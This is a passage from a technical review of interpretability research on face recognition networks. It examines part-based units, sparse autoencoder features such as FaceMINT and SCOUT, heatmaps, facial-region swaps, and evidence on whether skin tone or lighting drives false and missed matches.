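To test whether the units had spread out, Yin and colleagues averaged the position of each unit's peak over 1,000 photographs, after correcting for the turn of the head. In 96 × 96 pictures, these positions lay on average 6.9 pixels from their common centre in an unmodified network, 17.1 with the overlap penalty, and 18.7 with both terms. Each unit's peak also moved less from photograph to photograph. In the examples shown, units stayed with the same part of the face when the head turned, so those units were not tied to fixed positions in the picture.

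Yin and colleagues picked out "nose" units by where their responses peaked, then used only those units to search 300 photographs for another picture of the same person. The right picture came first 69% of the time, compared with 71% for eye units and 58% for mouth units. Guessing would succeed about 0.3% of the time, so the units carry a lot of information about identity. But each unit also receives input from deep layers that cover a wide area of the face, so one that peaks at the nose may be using the eyes as well. Repeating the search with swapped noses would show how much of the information comes from the nose.

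Lin and colleagues wanted a similar result without covered faces. They added a term that favours maps with at most two peaks by comparing each map with 400 templates. This reduced the number of peaks, from 3.7 to 2.6 per map in one network, but overlap with labelled facial parts hardly improved. The average IoU rose in 13 of 15 comparisons, by no more than about 0.015, while the choice between two VGG designs made a difference of about 0.12.

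The table compares each modified network with the same design trained without the extra terms. For IJB-A, a set of difficult photographs and video frames, it gives the share of same-person pairs accepted at a threshold that also accepts 1% of different-person pairs. For Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), it gives accuracy.

| Network | Test | Unmodified | With extra terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-Net (Yin and colleagues) | IJB-A | 74.3% | 79.3% |
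| ResNet-50 (Yin and colleagues) | IJB-A | 94.8% | 94.6% |
| VGG13 (Lin and colleagues) | LFW | 91.95% | 92.15% |
| VGG16 (Lin and colleagues) | LFW | 93.20% | 94.08% |
| VGG19 (Lin and colleagues) | LFW | 90.96% | 91.75% |

None of the networks clearly loses accuracy. CASIA-Net's improvement comes mostly from training on covered faces, since an unmodified CASIA-Net that was also trained on them reached 78.9%. The stronger ResNet-50's tiny drop is well within the variation between test runs, and at a stricter threshold the modified network did slightly better than the original (87.9% against 86.0%).

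It isn't yet clear that a highly accurate network can have part-based units without losing accuracy. Yin and colleagues measured the spread of the units only in CASIA-Net, the weaker design. Lin and colleagues used only fairly weak VGG networks. They avoided ResNets because the connections that carry a block's input past the block mix patterns from several layers in one map.

These methods also provide little evidence about ordinary face recognition networks, which are trained without such terms. They are poorly suited to skin tone because a penalty that confines each unit to a few positions discourages any unit from responding to skin across the whole face. The network would have to spread information about skin tone over many local units.

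## Sparse autoencoders: FaceMINT and SCOUT

Unlike extra training terms, a sparse autoencoder doesn't change the network that researchers want to understand. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each finished embedding as a limited number of active features, drawn from a list of thousands. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one thing people can name, which the embedding's own 512 numbers usually don't. Two projects led from the University of Ljubljana, FaceMINT and SCOUT, have tried this on face recognition.

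### Fitting thousands of features into 512 numbers

For an embedding $x$, the first half of the autoencoder (the encoder) computes an activation $f_n(x)$ for each feature $n$. The second half (the decoder) uses these activations to build a copy of the embedding:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_n f_n(x)\, d_n$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so each feature is either off or active to some degree. Each feature also has a direction $d_n$ in the embedding space, and the copy is a sum of the active features' directions. Training requires no labels. In the basic version, which *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes, it adjusts the weights to reduce

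$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_n |f_n(x)|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises feature activations, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features per face. A TopK autoencoder drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest activations, while a JumpReLU autoencoder sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero.

A sparse autoencoder can separate concepts that share units. Suppose an embedding has two numbers but carries three concepts: glasses along (1, 0), beards along (−0.5, 0.87) and caps along (−0.5, −0.87). The first number rises with glasses and falls with beards and caps, while the second rises with beards and falls with caps, so neither represents a single concept. An autoencoder with three features can tell the concepts apart by measuring how far the embedding points in each of the three directions. For a face with only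 glasses, the results are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and after ReLU only the glasses feature is active. But a face with all three has the embedding (0, 0), the same as a face with none, so the method relies on most concepts being absent from most faces.

A sparse autoencoder also can't separate every feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method based only on reconstructing the data can reliably distinguish two features that always occur together. Skin tone and ancestry often occur together in face collections, though not always.

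The activity penalty can even favour mixtures. Suppose "young", "male" and "Asian" were perpendicular directions of length 1. Describing a young Asian man with three separate features would add $3\lambda$ to the loss. A single feature pointing along their sum would need an activation of only $\sqrt{3}$, adding about $1.7\lambda$. If the combination is common enough, giving it its own feature reduces the average loss. One of FaceMINT's features is labelled "young male Asians".

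### What people saw in FaceMINT's features

In *FaceMINT*, Rot, Jutreša and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on embeddings of Glint360K, a collection of about 17 million face photographs. The embeddings came from AdaFace, a convolutional network, and SwinFace, a transformer.

Each autoencoder had 65,536 features, too many to examine, so the researchers sampled 200 from each. They chose only features active on between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 of the photographs, and rejected any that responded to only one person. Two examiners then looked at up to 256 of the photographs that activated each feature most, and counted the feature as interpretable if they agreed on what most of those photographs had in common. The paper presents 16 of these features, and the researchers acknowledge that relatively few features had an obvious meaning.

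They then showed 89 participants the photographs that activated each of 11 features most strongly, and the participants described in their own words what the photographs had in common. The last column gives the number of different people pictured in each feature's top 256 photographs.

| Researchers' label | Network | Respondents who agreed | People pictured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caricatures, comics | AdaFace | 98.9% | 132 |
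| Infants | AdaFace | 97.7% | 122 |
| Older men, beards | AdaFace | 97.7% | 65 |
| Bald white men | AdaFace | 97.7% | 246 |
| Young male Asians | AdaFace | 95.5% | 50 |
| Bindi | AdaFace | 88.8% | 41 |
| Overweight | AdaFace | 59.6% | 87 |
| Mouth obstructed | SwinFace | 95.5% | 234 |
| Squinting | SwinFace | 24.7% | 170 |
| Red cheeks | SwinFace | 19.1% | 230 |
| Large forehead | SwinFace | 16.9% | 233 |

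The other five labels were eyeglasses, baseball caps, dark hair, Arab headdress and nasolabial folds, the creases between the nose and the corners of the mouth.

The high scores are good evidence that the photographs in each set have something obvious in common. They are weaker evidence for the exact labels, because the researchers judged which answers agreed with theirs, and they were generous. For "infants", they accepted answers like "They all look very young". The researchers also say that agreement was above chance for every feature, but it isn't clear how much agreement to expect by chance when people can write anything. Showing respondents the photographs that score highest on ordinary units of the embedding, or on random directions, would have given a better baseline.

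The three low scores matter most here because squinting, red cheeks and a large forehead are the surveyed features closest to the shape or colour of a facial part. The labels might still be right, since people asked what 256 strangers have in common may not think of foreheads. But the judgment of two examiners is not enough to establish these features.

All three also came from SwinFace, whose developers trained it to estimate age, expression and facial attributes as well as to recognize identity. Any of the extra tasks could have produced a feature for squinting or red cheeks. In *Interpreting Face Recognition Templates using Natural Language Descriptions*, Manojlovska, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict attributes from both networks' embeddings. For brown eyes, the AUC was 1.00 with SwinFace and 0.76 with AdaFace. Some of that gap may come from how they prepared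 the photographs, because their AUC for gender from AdaFace was only 0.75, while Terhörst and colleagues predicted gender from ArcFace embeddings almost perfectly. The AdaFace features are still the safest evidence of what training on identity produces.

Some of those features may partly respond to specific individuals. One person appears in 92 of the 256 photographs that most strongly activate the bindi feature, and another appears in 77 of the top 256 for the feature for older men with beards. Rot and colleagues judge that their features are only marginally more focused on particular people than a random sample would be, which is fair on average but not for these two features.

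Mixed labels also appear without sparse autoencoders. In *Discovering Intersectional Bias via Directional Alignment in Face Recognition Embeddings*, Serna (2025) applied a much simpler method to four networks trained on identity. It starts from a small group of similar faces, averages their embeddings with equal weight for each person, adds the face whose embedding is closest in direction to that average, and repeats. The resulting groups included young Indian women, older Indian men in turbans, and Chinese men with moustaches in black-and-white photographs. The last group mixes ancestry, sex and facial hair with a property of the picture.

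### Removing the beard, the cap and the glasses

Photographs that share a beard can also share something less visible that the feature responds to. To check, Rot and colleagues edited the supposed cause out of photographs and measured the feature again. They edited 62 photographs for the bindi feature and 16 for each of the others.

| Feature | Edit | Activation before | Activation after | Similarity of the two embeddings |
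|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older men, beards | Removed the beard | 1.67 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Bald white men | Added hair | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Baseball caps | Removed the cap | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Eyeglasses | Removed the glasses | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.88 |
| Bindi | Removed the dot | 1.73 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Average | | 1.12 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

These effects are large enough that even small samples show they are real. The beard feature fell to zero in all 16 photographs. If those photographs were a random sample of the faces that activate it, we could be 95% confident that the feature would fall to zero for at least 83% of such faces.

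But the edits test only part of each label. Removing a beard shows that the feature depends on the beard, but doesn't test whether it also depends on the man being older. Adding hair to bald white men doesn't test the "white" part of the label, and an automatic classifier classified only 172 of that feature's 256 strongest faces as White. Darkening the bald men's skin without changing their facial features would have been a simple test of whether skin tone matters. The researchers could also have added beards and glasses to faces without them, to see whether the corresponding features switched on. And they didn't test edits for any of the three features that most respondents had failed to recognise.

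The bindi feature kept nearly a quarter of its activation after the dot was gone. It may also respond to the women who wear bindis, or to the few individuals who appear often in the photographs that activate it most strongly.

Rot and colleagues also count the active features before and after each edit. For the beard photographs, the count fell from about 942 to 940, and they conclude that the edit switched off the labelled feature and left the rest active. The count can't establish this, because some features could switch off while others switch on. More importantly, it doesn't measure changes in strength. The original and edited embeddings had an average similarity of 0.72, about the same as Leroy and colleagues found between two different photographs of one person with an ArcFace network. Since the autoencoder copies the embedding almost perfectly, many of its other features must have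 changed strength when the beard disappeared.

The same count suggests that this autoencoder isn't very sparse, since it uses about 940 active features to describe 512 numbers. The average was also 942 for photographs with caps and for photographs with bindis, and it hardly varied within each group. If hundreds of features were switching on and off from face to face, the count should vary more, so most of the 940 are probably active for nearly everyone. Rot and colleagues found no pattern in the overwhelming majority of features that are active on more than 10% of the photographs. The named features seem to mark unusual things about a face, while most of the information that identifies the face seems to be in features that nobody can name.

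### Finding a feature from a text prompt

*SCOUT* replaces the examiners with CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures to score how well a phrase fits a picture. Its autoencoders are also much smaller, each with 8,192 features, of which an average of 32 are active per face. The researchers trained one autoencoder on Glint360K embeddings from each of four networks: an ArcFace network, two AdaFace networks (one convolutional and one a transformer), and a Swin transformer. Unlike SwinFace, all four networks were trained with losses designed for identity.

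To find a feature for "bald", the researchers give CLIP three positive prompts ("bald person", "hairless head", "visible scalp") and three negative ones ("thick hair", "voluminous hair", "hair parting"). CLIP scores the training photographs, and the 1,024 highest and 1,024 lowest become the two comparison sets. If feature $n$ is active on a share $r_n^+$ of the first set and $r_n^-$ of the second, its selectivity for concept $c$ is

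$$S_n(c) = r_n^+(c) - r_n^-(c)$$

A feature that is active on 75% of the bald faces and 3% of the others scores 0.72. The ten features with the highest selectivity go on to a second test, which starts from the feature instead of the concept. Let $T_n$ be the 10,000 faces that activate it most, with at most one photograph per person, and let $s_c(I)$ be CLIP's score for face $I$, between 0 and 1. The agreement is the share of those faces that CLIP assigns to the concept:

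$$A_n(c) = \frac{\text{number of faces in } T_n \text{ with } s_c(I) > \tfrac{1}{2}}{10{,}000}$$

The researchers keep features with at least 80% agreement. Limiting each person to one photograph prevents anyone from dominating the set, as a single woman could with FaceMINT's bindi feature.

| Concept | Network | Selectivity | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | All four | 0.57–0.79 | 92–100% |
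| Animated faces | ArcFace | 0.77 | 81% |
| Long red hair | Swin | 0.59 | 84% |
| Overweight | ArcFace | 0.55 | 90% |
| Singing | AdaFace (transformer) | 0.51 | 90% |
| Forehead dot | AdaFace (convolutional) | 0.50 | 83% |
| Gray beard | ArcFace | 0.47 | 80% |
| Sunglasses | ArcFace | 0.36 | 90% |
| Smiling | ArcFace | 0.25 | 84% |

Luck is unlikely to explain these scores, even with 8,192 features to choose from. By a rough calculation, the best of that many random directions, each active as rarely as SCOUT's features, would reach a selectivity of only about 0.05, even for a concept that shifts the embeddings by as much as six standard deviations along its own direction. Several of SCOUT's concepts also match FaceMINT's (baldness, beards, being overweight, a dot on the forehead, drawn faces), although the two projects share researchers and training photographs.

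Together, the two tests catch labels that are too narrow reasonably well. For example, suppose a search for "bald" found a feature for men in general. Its selectivity might be high because many of the faces with voluminous hair would be women's, but its agreement would be low because most men aren't bald.

They are worse at catching labels that are too broad. A feature for bald white men would have an agreement of nearly 100% with "bald", and if two thirds of the bald faces were white men, its selectivity could be about 0.67, in the middle of the range SCOUT reports for baldness. To rule out such a feature, the researchers would have to measure selectivity separately for different groups of bald people. The smiling feature is active only 25 percentage points more often on smiling faces than on others, so it can't be a complete account of how the network encodes smiles.

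### What the reconstruction leaves out

Using only 32 features makes SCOUT's reconstructions less accurate. The average cosine similarity between an embedding and its reconstruction ranges from 0.77 to 0.83 across the four networks. FaceMINT's TopK autoencoders reach 0.9998 or better, but with 200 to 400 active features.

The squared cosine between an embedding and its reconstruction is the largest share of the embedding's squared length that the reconstruction can account for. SCOUT's features therefore account for 59% to 69% and miss 31% to 41%. The reconstruction errors of 0.0006 to 0.0008, which the researchers describe as low, match an average squared error over the 512 numbers of an embedding whose total squared length is 1. On that scale, an autoencoder that always output zero would have an error of only about 0.002.

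The missing part is large enough that it could contain something interesting. Parde and colleagues could read gender from a whole embedding even though gender explained only 0.45% of an average unit's variance, and the missing share is some 70 to 90 times as large as that.

Nose shape seems likely to be a concept that a sparse autoencoder would miss. A sparse feature works best for something that most faces lack, such as a cap or a bindi. Every face has a nose, and most noses are close to average length, so recording nose length would take up one of the 32 places available for each face and add little accuracy. An autoencoder might have a feature for very long noses and none for other lengths. Plesh and colleagues swapped noses between faces and showed that recognition networks can respond to nose shape, so its absence from SCOUT's examples is weak evidence that the networks don't encode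 it. Skin tone also varies continuously, and tones that are unusual in the training photographs tend to occur with particular ancestries, so a single feature could combine skin tone with other traits of that ancestry.

An experimenter could easily test this by subtracting each copy from its embedding, then training one classifier on the copies and another on what remains. If the remainder predicted nose width or Monk skin tone better than the copy did, the autoencoder would have discarded the concepts at issue. The researchers defend the compact design by saying they want a dictionary of concepts rather than a perfect copy. That is reasonable for finding some concepts, but it makes the dictionary a poor guide to which concepts are absent.

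### Why changing an attribute barely affects matching

SCOUT can also edit an embedding directly. To make someone balder, the researchers add $\alpha$ times the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and then scale the result back to length 1:

$$x' = \frac{x + \alpha\, \tilde{d}_n}{\|x + \alpha\, \tilde{d}_n\|}$$

A decoder turns $x'$ into a picture, and CLIP scores the picture using a separate set of prompts. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the average score for baldness rose by between 0.28 and 0.53, depending on the network. In the example shown, the embedding's similarity to the original stayed at about 0.93. The researchers present this as a way to control an attribute while preserving identity.

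The similarity tells us almost nothing about baldness, though. If $\tilde{d}_n$ is perpendicular to $x$, then the similarity has to be

$$\cos(x', x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

whatever the direction means. In a space of 512 dimensions, nearly every direction is close to perpendicular to a given embedding.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Any perpendicular direction | SCOUT's examples |
|---|---|---|
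| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 0.2 | 0.981 | 0.980–0.981 |
| 0.4 | 0.928 | 0.925–0.930 |
| 0.6 | 0.857 | 0.860 |

The researchers also tested matching by moving one photograph of each same-person pair in Labeled Faces in the Wild along every feature in turn, with $\alpha = 1$. Before the edits, the four networks missed 0.20% to 0.33% of true matches. Afterwards they missed 0.41% to 0.43% for the average feature and 0.63% to 0.73% for the worst. The researchers conclude that verification is essentially unchanged.

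That's true in absolute terms, but one would expect it even if a feature had nothing to do with identity. A perpendicular shift with $\alpha = 1$ divides a pair's similarity by about $\sqrt{2}$. A typical same-person pair would fall from 0.71 to 0.50, which is still twice the AdaFace threshold of 0.25 that Rot and colleagues use. SCOUT's threshold is also lenient, allowing one false match in 100, compared with one in a million in NIST's public test. Few pairs were close enough to the threshold for the shift to push them below it.

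The average feature increased missed matches by 30% to 105%, and the worst feature more than tripled them in two of the four networks. We can't tell how much of this effect is specific to any attribute, because the researchers don't report results for random directions. The spread between features hints that direction matters somewhat, but the differences amount to only a handful of pairs.

They also report only missed matches. If the network uses baldness to tell people apart, moving one man's embedding along the baldness direction should bring it closer to those of other bald men. For example, if two different people's embeddings have a similarity of zero and the second has a component of 0.3 along the baldness direction, moving the first with $\alpha = 1$ raises their similarity to about 0.21. Measuring false matches among bald people would therefore be a more revealing test than measuring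 missed matches across everybody.

SCOUT compares its edits with two methods that change a picture and pass it through the recognition network again. At the largest baldness gain each method could reach, which was close to 0.9 for all three, SCOUT's similarity was 0.91 and the others' were 0.49 and 0.55. The researchers argue that the comparison, if anything, favours the other methods, because those methods measure change from a picture they have already reconstructed. I'd put more weight on the fact that SCOUT's edited embedding never goes back through the network, which favours SCOUT.

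Real baldness may move an embedding in many directions at once. When Rot and colleagues added hair to photographs of bald men, the similarity fell to 0.75, although the editing itself may have contributed. To compare SCOUT's edits fairly with these photo edits, an experimenter could decode the edited embedding into a picture, run the picture through the network, and then measure the similarity.

Ethnicity was harder to change than baldness. SCOUT's largest gain for "East Asian" was 0.53, at a similarity of 0.76. If the shifts were perpendicular, the step was nearly twice as large as the one for baldness but had a smaller effect. One explanation is that the embedding encodes ancestry in many features, so strengthening one isn't enough.

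### Labels from an image-text model

SCOUT uses CLIP to select the faces that define a concept, check the feature, and score the edited pictures. Using different prompts for scoring protects against odd wording, but not against errors that CLIP makes regardless of wording. For example, if CLIP gave higher "dark skin" scores to dim photographs, SCOUT could find a feature for dim photographs, strengthen it, and receive a high score for dark skin.

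Manojlovska and colleagues, from the same group, provide some evidence on how far to trust CLIP with faces. They tested an unmodified version on VGGFace2 photographs labelled for 47 attributes. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

| Attribute | CLIP's AUC |
|---|---|
| Asian | 0.94 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.91 |
| Smiling | 0.88 |
| Bald | 0.85 |
| Black | 0.57 |
| White | 0.51 |
| Brown eyes | 0.48 |
| Senior | 0.42 |

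CLIP did well on most of the concepts featured in SCOUT, but was close to chance on "Black" and "White". Poor labels don't explain this, because classifiers using SwinFace embeddings predicted the same two labels with AUCs of at least 0.99. The prompts may be part of the reason, since Manojlovska and colleagues compared each picture with a description of one attribute. SCOUT contrasts positive prompts with negative ones, which should help. Even so, these results are a strong reason not to use CLIP alone to search for skin tone.

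Newer models may be more reliable. Serna labelled faces by majority vote among five image-text models and compared 1,000 of the results with human labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.75 and 0.97 for the ten or so attributes. But labels that agree with people's can also share their biases, and Cook and colleagues found that human raters judge skin tone partly by race.

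SCOUT's comparison sets can be chosen with ordinary labels instead of CLIP. For skin tone, an experimenter could take the sets from Skin Tone in the Wild, with the same precautions about ethnicity, source collection and lighting as for single units.

### No test yet of noses or skin tone

Neither paper tests the shape of the nose, eyes or mouth, and neither separates skin tone from ethnicity. Rot and colleagues mention a big nose and a small mouth as examples of what later layers may capture, but don't measure either. "Mouth obstructed" concerns whatever covers the mouth, and squinting is an expression, so these features don't describe the shape of the mouth or eyes. "Young male Asians", "bald white men" and "East Asian" all involve ancestry, but nobody has checked whether those features respond to skin colour, face shape or both. As of December 2026, no later study appears to have used a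 sparse autoencoder to answer these questions.

Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026) collected better labels for noses in *AlignFace*. They showed people a face and two edited versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original in one respect, such as nose shape, nose size, eye shape or skin colour. They kept about 72,000 judgments across 20 attributes. An experimenter could check whether a feature's activation changes more for the version whose nose people judged less similar. Each version differs in at least three attributes, so the analysis would have to account for the others. The faces would be less useful for skin tone, because all 120 people in the set are White or Asian.

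Researchers could also apply the autoencoder before the network discards location. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on the grid of activations in the last stage of a network that classifies aircraft. Several features matched recognisable parts of the aircraft, though some responded to more than one thing and the locations were coarse. In a face recognition network, the same approach would give every feature its own activation map. Researchers could test these maps with outlined, shifted and covered noses, as they would test the map of an ordinary unit.

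## Changing the face: do matches depend on facial parts and skin tone?

A face recognition network could have units for noses and features for beards without using them to recognise people. To find out what it uses, researchers can change a face and see whether the match score changes. If they can't change the face, they can compare photographs that already differ in the way they want to test, though these usually differ in other ways too.

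### Which pixels matter most

Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, mapped the most influential pixels in photographs of 1,000 celebrities for nine face recognition networks. For each pair of photographs of one person, they calculated how a small change in each activation would affect the similarity of the two embeddings. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $g^k_{ij}$ is the corresponding gradient, the heatmap is

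$$M_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \text{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})\, A^k_{ij}\right)$$

A location in the picture therefore scores highly if channels are active there and the similarity is sensitive to those channels. Face-parsing software then assigned each influential pixel to a region of the picture.

The table averages the results over the nine networks. The middle column includes every pixel with more than a marginal influence. These pixels cover almost the whole face, so the column is a rough guide to the size of each region.

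| Region | Share of all influential pixels | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Nose | 10.3% | 21.7% |
| Eyes | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Eyebrows | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Mouth | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Rest of the face | 56.3% | 53.1% |
| Hair | 10.2% | 5.2% |

The nose accounts for 19% to 30% of the top 1% of pixels, depending on the network, which is about twice its share of all influential pixels. The mouth's share is only slightly larger among the top pixels than among all influential ones. More than half of the top pixels are on the cheeks, forehead and other areas outside the named parts.

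To check the maps, the researchers blackened the 1% of pixels that scored highest. The similarity of same-person pairs, which averaged about 0.47, fell by 0.115, compared with 0.029 when they blackened the same number of random pixels. This is reassuring because the paper keeps the positive gradients of one minus the similarity, which, taken literally, would mark places that make the two photographs less alike. But random pixels can fall on the background or hair, so part of the difference may reflect only that faces matter more than backgrounds. Choosing random pixels from the middle of the face would have been a stricter test.

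The researchers also conclude that the networks focus on different areas for different people, but the figures for individuals make this less clear. The nose's average share ranged from 18% to 25% across ten people, but from 4% to 44% across photographs of one of them. Pose, lighting and expression seem to matter at least as much as who is in the picture.

### Why a heatmap over the nose doesn't establish a nose concept

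A heatmap shows where a change to the image would affect the match score, but to say that a network has a nose concept is to say what kind of change would affect it. When a heatmap highlights the nose, the network may be comparing nose shapes, or it may be using the distance between the eyes and the mouth, which runs across the nose. It may also give more weight to the middle of the image, where alignment puts every nose. Lighting is another possible explanation, since the nose often has shiny highlights, which is why Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022) left it out of their measure of skin brightness in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*.

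The choice of layers makes the problem worse. Borsukiewicz and colleagues used nine convolutional layers close to the input because those layers produce the most detailed maps, but their units are unlikely to represent a whole nose. Deeper units are better candidates, but their maps are coarser. One deep layer that the researchers mention produces maps of only 3 × 3 values.

Williford, May and Byrne (2020) also point out in *Explainable Face Recognition* that maps for a pair of faces almost always highlight the nose and the area around the eyes. Such maps do little to explain why a network matched a photograph to one person and not to someone similar.

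### Changing one part at a time

Williford and colleagues therefore made pictures in which they knew what had changed. They started with 561 photographs of 95 people and used software to replace one region at a time, such as the nose, mouth or eyebrows, with a newly generated one, leaving everything else the same.

Let $P$ and $M$ be two photographs of one person, and $P'$ and $M'$ the same photographs with a new nose. The researchers kept a case for a given network only if

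$$s(P,M) > s(P,M') \qquad \text{and} \qquad s(P',M') > s(P',M)$$

where $s$ is the similarity. Both $s(P,M)$ and $s(P',M')$ also had to exceed a threshold that allows one false match in 10,000. In other words, the network had to treat the old nose and the new nose as belonging to two different people.

For a 101-layer ResNet, only 543 of the 3,648 cases (15%) passed. In these cases, replacing a single region changed which picture was the closer match. The nose swaps by Plesh and colleagues showed that the embedding responds to the nose region, but not that this response can change the result of a comparison.

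However, the 15% is not an estimate of how often matches depend on a single part. The second condition requires the software to give both photographs nearly the same new nose, so a case can fail because the two noses differ too much. Some replacements may also have been too similar to the original to notice. A network could also pass a case and still accept the person with the new nose, because the conditions don't require $s(P,M')$ to fall below the threshold. To measure how much each part matters, an experimenter could report the average drop from $s(P,M)$ to $s(P,M')$ for that part and compare it with the drop when the software regenerates the part without changing its shape.

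The researchers used the cases that passed to test heatmaps. They replaced the pixels that a map marked as important with the corresponding pixels from the edited photograph, and checked whether the network switched to the new identity. When the map could wrongly mark only 1% of the unedited pixels, a standard method switched the ResNet's answer in 21% of the nose cases, and the best method switched it in 74%. A standard heatmap can therefore miss much of the nose even when the two faces differ only in the nose.

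Under the same 1% limit, a method that builds its map from individual units inside the network switched only 7% of the eyebrow cases in the ResNet, while a method that covers small patches of the picture switched 72%. Williford and colleagues suggest that the network doesn't represent eyebrows separately from eyes, which would explain the gap. But the unit-based method did much better on eyebrows in the two other networks (33% and 49%), so the result may be specific to the ResNet.

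Replacing a nose changes both its shape and its texture, so even a clean result would not show which of the two matters. Williford and colleagues cite an earlier study of 3D-modelled faces, which concluded that texture affects matching much more than shape does.

### Does darker skin cause false matches?

In *Issues Related to Face Recognition Accuracy Varying Based on Race*, Krishnapriya's team used two networks to test the claim, common in news reports, that face recognition makes more errors the darker a person's skin. At a fixed threshold, African-American faces produced more false matches than White faces, while White faces produced more missed matches. The two groups also differ in face shape and hairstyle, so the comparison can't establish what caused the different error rates.

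To separate skin tone from race and gender, the team looked only at African-American men. If dark skin causes false matches, the darkest men should be over-represented among pairs of different people with unusually high similarity scores. The team took some pairs from just above the threshold for one false match in 10,000, and others from the middle of the score distribution, where a false match is very unlikely. Raters then judged the men's skin tone on a six-type scale.

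According to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), the ratings were nearly the same in both groups. Type V was the most common, followed by IV, VI and III. The result was similar after the team corrected the colours.

This experiment could have detected a large effect. Suppose 20% of ordinary pairs were two type VI men, and these pairs were twice as likely to produce a false match. They would then make up 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or 33%, of the likely false matches. With 500 pairs in each group, as in Krishnapriya and colleagues' later round of ratings, a rise from 20% to 33% would be easy to detect. The experiment could have missed smaller effects, particularly since the raters often disagreed. Almost none of the men had type I or II skin, so the experiment also doesn't compare dark skin with very light skin.

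Pairs with the same skin tone were over-represented among the likely false matches, though. This suggests that a similar tone makes the network more likely to match two faces, whether both are dark or both are lighter. Tone would be a reasonable cue, and using it doesn't imply more errors for dark skin in particular. But the finding comes from the first round, before colour correction. Two photographs taken in similar light also tend to get the same skin-tone rating, so the cue might be lighting instead.

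Error rates can also differ between races with similar skin lightness. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (2019) found that all four algorithms it tested needed a higher threshold for East Asian faces than for White faces to keep false matches equally rare. White and Asian people had similar skin lightness in the studio portraits that Thong and colleagues measured. Face shape, hue or the choice of training photographs is therefore a more likely explanation than dark skin.

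The evidence on how skin tone affects overall accuracy is mixed. *An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested five networks on web photographs labelled for skin tone. According to Wu and colleagues, accuracy fell from the lightest tone to the fifth, then rose at the sixth, the darkest. They also suspect that raters recognised some of the celebrities in these photographs and let race influence their ratings.

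Missed matches seem to depend in large part on the camera. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) describes a study in which African-American participants had more missed matches than White participants. Poor capture of less reflective skin explained this better than race did, and the effect didn't appear with every camera. NIST found that which group had more missed matches depended on image quality. White people had more with mugshots, while African-Americans had more with lower-quality pictures.

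### Two faces that are both too dark or both too bright

Wu and colleagues measured how brightness affects matches in 127,319 mugshots. They averaged the brightness of the skin on the upper part of the face and divided the photographs into five bands, from very dark to very bright, with 70% in the middle band. They then compared photographs of different people using ArcFace and a commercial system, with each system's match threshold set to give one false match in 10,000 for White men.

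The table shows false matches per million comparisons. "Extreme" means both photographs were in the very bright band for White people or the very dark band for African-Americans.

| Group | ArcFace, middle | ArcFace, extreme | Commercial, middle | Commercial, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 96 | 255 | 96 | 166 |
| White women | 359 | 1,014 | 528 | 921 |
| African-American men | 374 | 462 | 34 | 51 |
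| African-American women | 3,273 | 5,188 | 263 | 285 |

False matches rose when both photographs were very dark or both were very bright. Wu and colleagues argue that such photographs contain less detail to tell faces apart. False matches became less common when one photograph was dark and the other bright, falling to 168 per million for African-American men with ArcFace. Missed matches rise in these mixed pairs, because two photographs of the same person also look less alike.

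In the middle band, ArcFace made almost four times as many false matches for African-American men as for White men, while the commercial system made about a third as many for African-American men as for White men. If dark skin by itself caused false matches, the effect would be unlikely to reverse between two systems given the same photographs. The gap between men and women is also hard to explain by skin tone. African-American men and women had nearly the same average skin brightness (139 and 144 on a scale from 0 to 255), yet ArcFace made nearly nine times as many false matches for the women.

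Wu and colleagues use the word "exposure" for their bands, which is a little misleading because the brightness of skin in a photograph depends on its tone as well as on the light. These mugshots were taken under fairly consistent indoor lighting, so the dark band must contain many correctly exposed photos of people with very dark skin. Even within the middle band, African-American faces may be darker on average than White ones.

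One example does separate the effect of light from that of skin tone. Wu and colleagues show two different people whose similarity was 0.005 in well-exposed photographs and 0.339 in underexposed ones, although their skin was the same in both. Photographing many pairs of people in several kinds of light would measure the effect of light much better than the bands do.

*Lights, Camera, Matching* did a similar analysis for missed matches, using same-person pairs of women from the same mugshot collection. White women's pairs had lower similarity scores than African-American women's. The study measured the gap as the difference between the two average scores, in units of their typical spread:

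$$d' = \frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_2|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)/2}}$$

The researchers matched each White pair with an African-American pair whose two photographs differed in brightness by the same amount, then kept the pairs with the smallest differences.

| Pairs kept from each group | Average brightness difference | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 24% |
| 5,000 | 2.4 | 30% |
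| 1,000 | 0.5 | 47% |

Average scores rose in both groups, but more for White women. Overexposure is probably part of the reason. In about 40% of the White women's photographs whose skin brightness had a single peak, at least a quarter of the skin pixels were nearly white.

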